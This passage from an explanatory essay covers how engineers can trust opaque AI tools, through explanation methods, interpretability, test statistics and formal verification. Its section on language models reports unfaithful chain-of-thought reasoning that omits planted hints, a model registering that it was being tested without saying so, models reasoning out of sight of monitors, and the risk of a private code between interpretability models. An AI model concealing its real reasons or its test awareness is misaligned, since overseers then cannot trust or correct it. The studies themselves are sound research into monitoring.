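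heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Each A is a feature map, and each α is the average gradient of the score with respect to that map. The maps are coarse. In a common design, each map is a 7 by 7 grid over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A thin crack and the paint flaw next to it could easily fall in the same cell.

Even a perfect heatmap shows only which parts of the image the network used. If it highlights a bright spot on a fan blade, the inspector knows that the network used the spot, but not whether it treated the spot as a crack or as paint.

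### Explaining how a car body vibrates

Explanations are more useful when they refer to parts that engineers already discuss. A car body vibrates in characteristic shapes called modes. The whole shell may twist or bend, or a single area may vibrate alone. Specialists usually classify the modes by eye and repeat the work for each new variant of the car.

*Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (Son, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens system that does this classification. It represents the bare body shell as a network of structural regions, linked where they touch or pass loads to each other. A neural network repeatedly updates its description of each region using the neighbouring ones, then classifies the mode. Son and colleagues argue that ordinary explanation methods are often poorly connected to engineering terms. Their design maps the explanation back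 to the regions, so an engineer can see which parts of the shell led to the classification.

Such an explanation shows the engineer where to look. If the network classifies a mode as twisting mainly because of movement at the front, the engineer can check in the simulation that the rear turns the opposite way, as it should when the whole shell twists. If it does not, the classification is probably wrong, and the engineer has found this out without reviewing every mode from scratch.

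Son and colleagues also suggest combining explanations with estimates of the network's uncertainty to choose which simulation to run next. This could save a lot of time, because a detailed airflow simulation can take hours, but they present it as an extension they have not fully validated.

### Heatmaps of networks that know nothing

All these uses assume that the explanation is faithful to the black box. Adebayo and colleagues tested this for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, working back layer by layer from the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so the heatmaps should have changed completely. The heatmaps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but guided backpropagation, a method known for its sharp pictures, produced almost the same heatmap even when the later layers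 were random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn, and some methods again gave much the same pictures as before. They noted that these pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning. Because the hot spot on a fan blade has an edge, such a method would outline it neatly whatever the network did, and the inspector would probably find the outline convincing.

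These tests only rule out explanations that hardly depend on the network, so a method that passes them could still be unfaithful in other ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in methods other than heatmaps. Several families of methods, including some that work by experimenting on the network's internal parts, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

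Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. An overhaul shop could run a simple version of that test by asking the vendor for the same heatmap from an untrained copy of the network. If the two heatmaps look alike, the original gives no information about the blade tool.

### One alarm, several explanations

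Two explanations can both be calculated correctly and still disagree, because they answer different questions. The pump alarm is simple enough to show this:

| Method | Vibration | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Return this reading to normal and leave the other high | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Raise only this reading on a normal pump | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The LIME figures depend on how much weight the method gives to cases near the actual one. Here the actual pump has a weight of 1, a pump with one reading changed has ½, and a pump with both changed has ¼. With equal weights, LIME would give the same credits as SHAP, and with weights that fall off very steeply, its credits would approach those in the first row.

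Fixing the vibration would lower the probability of an alarm from 0.60 to 0.20, a fall of 0.40. SHAP credits vibration with 0.30, which an engineer could easily misread as the size of that fall.

All four methods at least agree that vibration matters more, but they may not agree on the ranking when a model has dozens of inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such disagreements at work, and few had a principled way to settle them.

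Kumar and colleagues made a more basic criticism of SHAP in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The formula needs the black box's output with some inputs missing, but the black box requires a full set, so the method has to fill the gaps. Both of the usual ways to fill them cause problems.

Suppose a pump has two vibration sensors, A and B, that always agree, and a black box uses only A. Its alarm output is 0.10 for a typical pump and 0.50 for this one, where both readings are high. One version of SHAP replaces each withheld reading with a value that fits the known ones. When it withholds A, it fills in a high value because B is high, so B alone raises the output to 0.50. A and B then get 0.20 credit each, although the black box doesn't use B. The other version chooses replacements without regard to the known readings. It correctly credits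 A with the whole 0.40, but it has to run the black box on a pump where A is high and B is normal, which never happens. This does no harm here, but if the black box used both sensors, its outputs for such impossible pumps could be almost anything, and SHAP would use them to calculate the credits.

The two versions differ in the values they assign to combinations. Shapley's theorem proves that the division is fair once someone has fixed those values, so it does not help to choose between the versions.

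### Experts may trust explanations for the wrong reason

The best argument for post-hoc explanation is that experts can compare it with their domain knowledge. But experts who do this can miss an unfaithful explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues cite 2023 research by Han and colleagues, which found that laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already believed.

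In the bearing example, a method that tended to highlight any strong vibration would often point to 108 hertz when the outer ring was damaged. The engineer would recognise the frequency and approve, even if the network had used the electrical noise. The explanation would get the physics right without showing how the network reached its answer.

Strange explanations are therefore more useful than reassuring ones. If an explanation attributes a warning to mains electricity, the engineer can filter out the 50 hertz signal, run the network again, and see whether the warning disappears. If it does, the engineer has found a real fault in the model, even if the explanation method was crude. The engineer can test a plausible explanation the same way, by filtering out 108 hertz and its multiples and checking whether the network still reports damage. Filtering creates a signal unlike any in the training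 data, so the network may react to the filtering itself. But it tests the network directly, unlike checking whether the explanation agrees with a textbook.

### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can give its reasons in words. An engineer might give one a pump's maintenance history and get back a diagnosis with a page of argument. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike with LIME or a heatmap, the network being explained writes the text itself, and each step can influence what comes next. The text may therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer, or it may only accompany a decision the network reached in some other way.

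Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often a model's stated reasons leave out a real one. Twelve reasoning models with publicly released weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, many of them in science. They then answered the same questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

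In 10,276 cases a hint written into the question changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another, and larger models were not reliably better. The type of hint also mattered:

| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
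| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A label attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The expert's opinion is probably the most relevant hint for engineering, since a work order may well include the line "chief engineer thinks it's the seal". A model that relied on that opinion could write a page of argument about pressures and flow rates without giving the chief engineer's view as a reason.

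These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent and the rate for expert opinions at 97.3 percent. The reasoning may often have mentioned the professor without giving the professor's view as a reason.

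Results also vary between studies. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, using a similar method, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard and updates to the model could explain the difference. All these figures come from exam questions with planted hints, so they don't give the error rate for a pump diagnosis. But they do show that a long and sensible argument can leave out a relevant influence.

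The final answer is less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An engineer who receives only the finished report would miss most of these mentions.

### Testing whether the stated steps matter

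Planted hints can reveal an omission, but they cannot show whether the steps a model writes down affect its answer. Researchers usually test this by editing the written steps, for example changing "flow: 40 litres per minute" to 60, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that this test makes reasoning look more faithful than it is.

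Its own test works inside the network. The researchers copy the internal activity that goes with the altered step into the original run, at the point where the model stated that step. A step counts only if the answer then changes to the one that the altered value implies, because any other change could mean that the copying merely disturbed the network. The more capable of the two models tested was more faithful. The weaker model's reasoning turned into narration as the tasks became harder, which is when an engineer would most want to depend on it.

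An engineer without access to the internals can still run a simpler check, similar to one in *Position* (2026). If the model's stated reason for a diagnosis is high hydrogen, the engineer changes the hydrogen value in the question and asks again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the stated reason was not decisive. *Position* also proposes training models to pass such checks. This might make their reasoning more faithful, but a model could also learn to pass only the checks used in training.

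A stronger remedy for calculations is to have a language model translate the problem into a short computer program, which an ordinary computer then runs to get the answer. Young cites this approach, by Lyu and colleagues, as faithful by construction, because the program is what produced the answer. An engineer can read the program line by line but still cannot see why the model chose it. Many judgements, such as whether a faint spot looks like paint, also do not translate into code.

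Reasoning that leaves things out can still be useful for supervision. Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can help a reader notice dangerous behaviour even if it does not match the computation exactly. But this works only if the model writes its reasoning down, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

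### Citations

Many systems built on language models also cite documents. A model might tell a technician to tighten a bolt to 40 newton-metres and cite a page in the manual. The citation is correct if the page gives that figure. It is faithful only if the model took the figure from the page, rather than recalling it from training and then looking for a matching page. Wallat and colleagues drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) and found that up to 57 percent of the citations in their experiments were unfaithful.

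Whether a model used the page it cites or relied on memory matters when the manual changes. If the manufacturer raises the figure from 40 to 45, a model that used the page would switch to 45, while one that relied on memory could keep answering 40 and cite the new edition in support. The difference may hardly matter for a single answer, because the technician can read the figure in the manual, but a technician who had stopped checking after twenty correct citations would not notice the error.

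Still, citations are easier to check than the other explanations in this section. A technician can verify a citation without knowing anything about the network, whereas almost nobody can judge a SHAP value by looking at it.

### Reading the network itself

Some researchers try to avoid unfaithful explanations by studying the network's internal activity directly. They try to work out what is represented by its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes an input. For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team has shifted its focus to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year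 earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating activations into ordinary language has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The more accurately the second copy can rebuild them, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not write this down, so reading its chain of thought would not have revealed it.

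The training rewards accurate rebuilding but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which word choice carries information that a human reader would not see. Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness when their scores leak information. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, and an engineer using such a tool would have to do the same.

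According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on tools of this kind, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can warn of problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention, though they cannot fully explain why the model gave a particular answer or rule out other influences on it.

Simpler tools have had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons, the smallest units of a network, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for that task.

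A few researchers are much more hopeful that neural networks can be fully understood. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early because it misread its best-known evidence. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, partly because almost no neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image network made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's design, and says that after ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

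Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for networks trained on thermal images, an inspector might one day learn which neurons responded to the bright spot and what else makes them respond, such as known cracks or paint flaws. The vendor would have to provide access to the network's activations, because a customer who can only submit images and receive scores sees just the inputs and outputs that LIME uses.

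## The case for relying on tested performance without understanding

An inspector may be unable to find out why a network gave a blade a score of 0.97, but can still check how often such scores are right. Some philosophers and engineers think a good test record is enough to justify acting on a system's advice, even if nobody understands how the system works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Vallor and Wu, 2020) observes that people generally take this view of machine learning already, without stating it, though the title indicates that the paper considers the view insufficient.

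Philosophers first worked out the argument for computer simulations, which engineers relied on long before neural networks became common.

### Believing a result without checking the steps

A mathematician can justify a theorem by checking each step of its proof. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, pointed out that nobody can check every step of a large simulation. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps relevant to justifying its result, and essentially opaque if no human could know them all. A simulated car crash may involve trillions of calculations, so it is essentially opaque even though the physics is in standard textbooks.

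Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that an engineer may believe a simulation's result without checking every step, provided the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. If justified belief required checking every step, engineers could not justifiably believe most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek call their view computational reliabilism. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine, where a good cup makes it more likely that the next cup will be good only if the machine is reliable.

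Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that people who rely on a computer should be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak but differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people it would affect, so the timing deserved more confidence than the size.
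- The record of past successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

They admit that they cannot measure how much reliability each source adds. Each method of checking also needs its own justification, and they do not say where this chain ends.

This list suits a crash simulation better than a blade-inspection tool. Engineers can verify a simulation against the equations it should solve, but no equations describe what a crack looks like in a thermal image. A trained network therefore depends much more on validation, which in turn depends on the quality of the test data.

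*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against treating test accuracy as sufficient. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had apparently not just memorised the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because nothing in the system or the science behind it connects the shape of a face with what makes someone a criminal.

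Blade inspection could have a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a shop tests its tool against old inspection records. The blade that inspectors passed in 2015 with the note "paint" would count as sound, so passing it would be scored as correct and finding the crack as a false alarm. A high score would show that the tool agreed with past inspectors, including when they were wrong. To find out whether the tool detects cracks, the shop needs blades that someone has cut open or that later broke.

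### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for putting accuracy before explanation, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible theory about how breast cancer returns led surgeons to remove far more tissue than necessary, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. London argues that belief in a system's output should rest on careful measurements of its accuracy on the task it will perform, and that these are better evidence than an explanation where theories are incomplete.

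London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate how a bridge will carry its load and to explain each design choice. This contrast limits how far the argument applies to engineering. If an AI system recommends a thinner girder, an engineer can reasonably demand a calculation, because a correct recommendation should agree with established mechanics. But nobody has an equally good theory of when eighty-year-old cable insulation will fail in a wet manhole, so a tested prediction may be the best evidence available in that case.

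London would also restrict each system to the decision it has been tested for. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed them. The same could happen with a pump that rarely fails because technicians inspect it every week. A prediction of low risk could pass every test, but nobody would have tested whether a manager could safely use it to cancel the inspections.

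*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) questions whether interpretability should be a goal at all. Krishnan argues that people usually want it as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that they should consider every way of achieving that end. Tracing a network's calculations may not justify its answer. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

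On this view, a blade tool's output needs a justification, which need not describe how the tool works internally. If the shop wants to know how often the tool misses cracks, testing it on cracked blades is more direct than reading its weights. But testing does not serve every purpose. The engineer with the broken hydrogen sensor needed to know how much that sensor had added to one transformer's risk, which no overall accuracy figure could have shown. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

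### Do human experts meet the standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. Nobody can inspect the processes in an expert's brain, and experts explain their decisions after the fact, in terms of beliefs and aims. If courts and companies accept such explanations from people, Zerilli and colleagues see little reason to demand more detailed ones from software.

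A similar dispute concerns science. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, do not adequately explain how scientists can trust results that depend on opaque AI. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that uncertainty is inevitable in science even without AI, because any conclusion drawn from data could be wrong. Requiring full transparency before trusting AI may therefore be unusually demanding.

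In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some kinds of situation, with automated transport as one example. There are reasons to agree with them in engineering. A vendor may install the same tool in every shop, and its blind spot goes with it, while an inspector's blind spot affects only the blades that inspector sees. Developers can also repair a tool if they understand the fault, whereas knowing which neurons fired in an inspector's brain would not help anyone retrain them.

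The most important difference between people and networks is how much a test reveals about them. An examiner who watches a trainee judge thirty blades correctly can assume that the trainee would also cope with a blade photographed upside down, because people who have the first skill nearly always have the second, but nobody can assume this about a network. Zerilli and colleagues are right that opacity alone should not disqualify a system, since engineers already rely heavily on colleagues whose reasoning is opaque. But software may need a much longer test than a person does.

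### One serious error

Humphreys accepted that reliability could replace transparency, but later raised a problem for this view. If a system that is almost always right makes one disastrous mistake, its success rate barely changes, yet people may reasonably stop regarding it as reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds by suggesting that the system be run again under the same conditions. If the error does not return, it may have been a random glitch, and the system can still be considered reliable. If it does return, the fault is systematic, and engineers should find out which of their reasons for trusting the system was wrong, missing, or valid only under narrower conditions.

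This is sensible advice for investigating a disaster after it happens, but an engineer deciding today whether to use the tool needs to know how rare such errors are and how rare they have to be. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) criticises computational reliabilism for giving no threshold at which a system becomes reliable, and argues that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. Statistics can show how much testing a given threshold requires, though it cannot set the threshold.

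### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tool has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would give such a record only 5 percent of the time:

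(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 10,000 inspections without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound is 3 / 10,000, or about one failure in 3,300 inspections. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but a tool with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. If the tool fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and after two failures it is about 6.3 / n.

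Only cracked blades count as trials of whether the tool misses cracks. If one blade in a thousand has a crack, 10,000 inspections will include only about ten cracked blades. A tool that finds all ten could still be missing 26 percent of cracks, because a tool with that miss rate has about a 5 percent chance of finding all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the tool misses no more than 1 percent, the shop has to test it on about 300 cracked blades without a miss, and ordinary work would take about 300,000 inspections to supply that many. The shop would do better to collect cracked blades from elsewhere or make artificial cracks, though it would have to show that the artificial cracks look like real ones.

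The trials also have to be independent. Thirty images of each of ten cracked blades amount to fewer than 300 independent trials, because a tool that recognises a crack in one image will probably recognise it in the others.

### A billion hours

For the most dangerous failures, testing would take impossibly long. Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, but the developers could not change the software during that time, because the results would apply only to the version tested.

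In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the possible ways around this and found that none worked. One was to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults and then extrapolate. But at very low rates, the failures are so far apart that collecting enough of them also takes too long.

Redundancy looks more promising. If two programs each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing one program to the 30,000-hour level is feasible. Showing that the failures are independent is harder, because the only direct evidence is how often both programs fail together, and collecting it would again take billions of hours. An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 also gives good reason to doubt independence. Programmers separately wrote 27 versions of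 the same program, and in a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what someone should believe about a system after it has run for t hours without failing. If the person starts with no opinion about its failure rate (in mathematical terms, with every rate equally plausible), the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

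t / (t + s)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 99 percent chance of running another 10 hours without failure, but only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000. A 50 percent chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. Greater confidence is justified only if there is other evidence beforehand, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof about the program. The confidence then comes mostly from that evidence, with the test adding very little.

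Because computers are much faster now, simulation could provide many more test hours than real flights, but it would establish the failure rate only in the simulator. If 10,000 machines each simulated flight a thousand times faster than real time, they would complete 3 billion hours in under two weeks. To apply the resulting failure rate to real aircraft, engineers would need to know that the simulator includes every condition that could cause a failure once in a billion hours, and they cannot include a condition that nobody has thought of. This is one reason regulators ask for learning assurance as well as test results.

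### Where testing is enough

Most engineering advice does not need to meet such an extreme target. Much smaller tests can support more modest claims:

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Test without a failure |
|---|---|
| The tool finds at least 90 percent of cracks | 29 cracked blades |
| The tool finds at least 99 percent of cracks | 299 cracked blades |
| A warning system fails at most once in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 uses |
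| A flight system fails catastrophically at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Engineers have long used the 29-crack test to qualify conventional inspection methods that involve no AI.

Testing works best when the right answer arrives soon and an occasional error is tolerable. A grid operator who forecasts electricity demand an hour ahead can check 8,760 results in a year. If no error in that year exceeds the spare generating capacity, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the chance of such an error in any hour. This is too optimistic because a heatwave can disturb the forecasts for days. Treating each day as one trial gives a more cautious bound of 3 / 365, or 0.8 percent of days. If the operator can also call on emergency measures, that may well be good enough, and nobody has to understand the model. Testing also suits rankings of which pumps or cables to inspect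 next, since a poor ranking wastes some work but leaves the other safeguards in place.

Having a person make the decision can further lower the reliability the tool needs, but by less than one might expect. Suppose the blade tool misses 1 crack in 100 and an inspector working alone misses 10 in 100. If their misses are independent, the two together will miss 1 crack in 1,000. If the inspector passes every blade that the tool passes, they will miss 10 in 1,000, the same as the tool alone. Their misses may also overlap because some cracks are hard for both to detect.

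The shop should therefore test the inspector and the tool together, as Schmidt and Blatt's argument implies. They hold that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how they interpret the screen. One of their examples is a robot that maps radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory. The map can show radiation from solid objects, but it may miss contamination in other forms, and gamma rays can hide alpha or beta radiation. An officer who knows this can use the map safely, while one who doesn't might walk into a contaminated room, and testing the robot alone would not reveal that difference.

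### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket is the classic engineering example of that assumption failing, though its software was conventional and used no machine learning. The navigation unit included a module from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had always worked. On its first flight in June 1996, Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. As Durán describes, a number representing that speed became too large for the 16 bits the software had allotted to it. The unit failed, the rocket swerved, and about 37 seconds after launch it broke up and destroyed itself. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

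The Ariane 4 flights were good evidence about how the inertial reference system would behave on that rocket, but more of them would not have shown how it would behave at Ariane 5's higher speed. Engineers could have found the fault by testing the system with Ariane 5's planned trajectory or by inspecting the code, which was readable.

Machine learning programs, like conventional software, can perform well until conditions change, and often no single line of code is responsible for the failure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition programs that developers had built before people commonly wore masks. Without masks, the most accurate programs failed to match a person with their own photograph about 0.3 percent of the time. When masks were digitally added, this rose to about 5 percent, and many other programs that had performed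 well failed between 20 and 50 percent of the time.

Even a large test may contain few examples of a particular condition. Suppose the blade tool makes no errors on 10,000 blades with different kinds of paint:

| Paint | Blades tested | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9,000 | 0.03 percent |
| Older type | 900 | 0.3 percent |
| Rare type | 100 | 3 percent |
| Introduced after the test | 0 | None |

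The overall bound of 0.03 percent is correct for a future mix of blades like the one in the test. But it would mislead an airline whose whole fleet has the rare paint, and it does not apply to an airline that has switched to the new paint.

Engineers can reduce this risk by restricting the tool to its operating domain and monitoring its inputs. If the new paint makes the images brighter, a simple program can detect the change and withdraw the tool before anyone knows whether its scores are wrong. But a new alloy might crack differently without changing the general look of the images, and the program would not detect that.

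Understanding is most useful when conditions change, even to someone who mainly trusts tests. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings or doctors from making the best use of it. An engineer who knew that a tool for detecting cracks in blades relied on the brightness of the paint would know to test it again before the shop changed paint suppliers. With an opaque tool, the engineer has to guess which changes matter or repeat the test after every change, and each test requires a new set of cracked blades.

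## The case for checking each answer instead of the model

A test record helps an engineer predict how good a tool's answers will be. If the engineer can check each answer directly, that prediction matters much less, because the check works just as well when the tool is unreliable or far outside its operating domain.

Many problems are harder to solve than to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

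### A dispatch plan with a proof attached

Grid operators have to decide how much power each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, a task they call dispatch. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW). Generator A costs 20 per megawatt-hour and can supply up to 70 MW. Generator B costs 30 and has plenty of capacity. A black box recommends 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which costs

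70 × 20 + 30 × 30 = 2,300 per hour

The operator can see that this plan meets demand and stays within A's limit. With two generators, the operator can also see that the cheaper one should run at full output. On a grid with hundreds of generators and thousands of limits, nobody can see whether a cheaper plan exists, but a short proof can show whether one does. For the proof in this example, the black box only has to supply two more numbers: a price of 30 on each megawatt of demand and a price of 10 on each megawatt of A's limit.

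Let a and b be the outputs of the two generators in any plan at all. The cost of that plan is

20a + 30b = 30(a + b) − 10a

Every valid plan has a + b = 100, and a is never more than 70, so the cost is at least 30 × 100 − 10 × 70 = 2,300. The recommended plan costs exactly 2,300, so no valid plan is cheaper.

Mathematicians call this linear programming duality. If y is the price on demand and z is the price on A's limit, the operator has to check that z is not negative, that y is no more than B's cost of 30, and that y − z is no more than A's cost of 20. If the prices pass these checks, every valid plan costs at least 100y − 70z. When all costs and limits are linear, as they are here, some prices give a bound equal to the lowest possible cost.

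The operator doesn't have to trust the source of the prices either, because bad prices can't make a bad plan look optimal. At worst, they fail to prove that a good plan is optimal. Prices of 25 and 5, for example, also pass the checks, but they prove only that the cost is at least 2,150. If the black box had recommended 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, at a cost of 2,400, the prices of 30 and 10 would show that this was at most 100 above the cheapest plan.

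The operator can also see from the prices that one more megawatt of demand would cost 30, because B would have to supply it, and that one more megawatt of capacity at A would save 10. This explains why the plan is good without describing how the black box found it, so the operator need not worry whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

On real grids, operators must decide which generators to switch on, and the physics of alternating current is not linear, so the prices may not prove that a plan is the cheapest. They might show only that its cost is within 1 percent of the minimum, which is often good enough.

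### Checking a network's answers in advance

A grid operator may have minutes to check a plan, but when an aircraft is on a collision course, there are only seconds. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a neural network's answers before anyone uses the network. Formal verification does this by proving that every input in a given range produces an output that meets a stated condition. It does not require anyone to understand what the network has learned.

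The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, gently or sharply. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. In a prototype, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot show that a network never misbehaves between the tested points.

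Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that compute max(0, x), passing on positive numbers and turning negative ones into zero. If we knew which units were passing numbers on, the rest of the network would be linear and easy for a verifier to analyse. But there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of units passing numbers on and units outputting zero.

A network with two units shows how a verifier can avoid trying them all. Its input x is a sensor reading between 0 and 2:

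h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

alarm score = h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants proof that the score never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first calculates that h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, so the score is at most 2. That bound is too loose, so the verifier splits the range at x = 1. Below 1, h₂ is zero and the score equals x, which is less than 1. At 1 and above, the score is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. This single split proves the limit holds for all of the infinitely many readings in the range. If the score could exceed 1.5, the verifier would search for a reading that showed it, called a counterexample.

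The Reluplex solver puts off splitting as long as it can. It starts with values that may break some of the network's rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it several times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough for the solver to determine the state of all the others.

Katz and colleagues proved, for 42 of the networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with another aircraft directly ahead. One proof took about 8 hours and the other about 3.5 hours. A different property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others. Reluplex also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, a fault that the developers planned to fix by retraining. Because Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, Katz and colleagues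 do not claim that its results are strictly guaranteed.

### What verifiers can handle now

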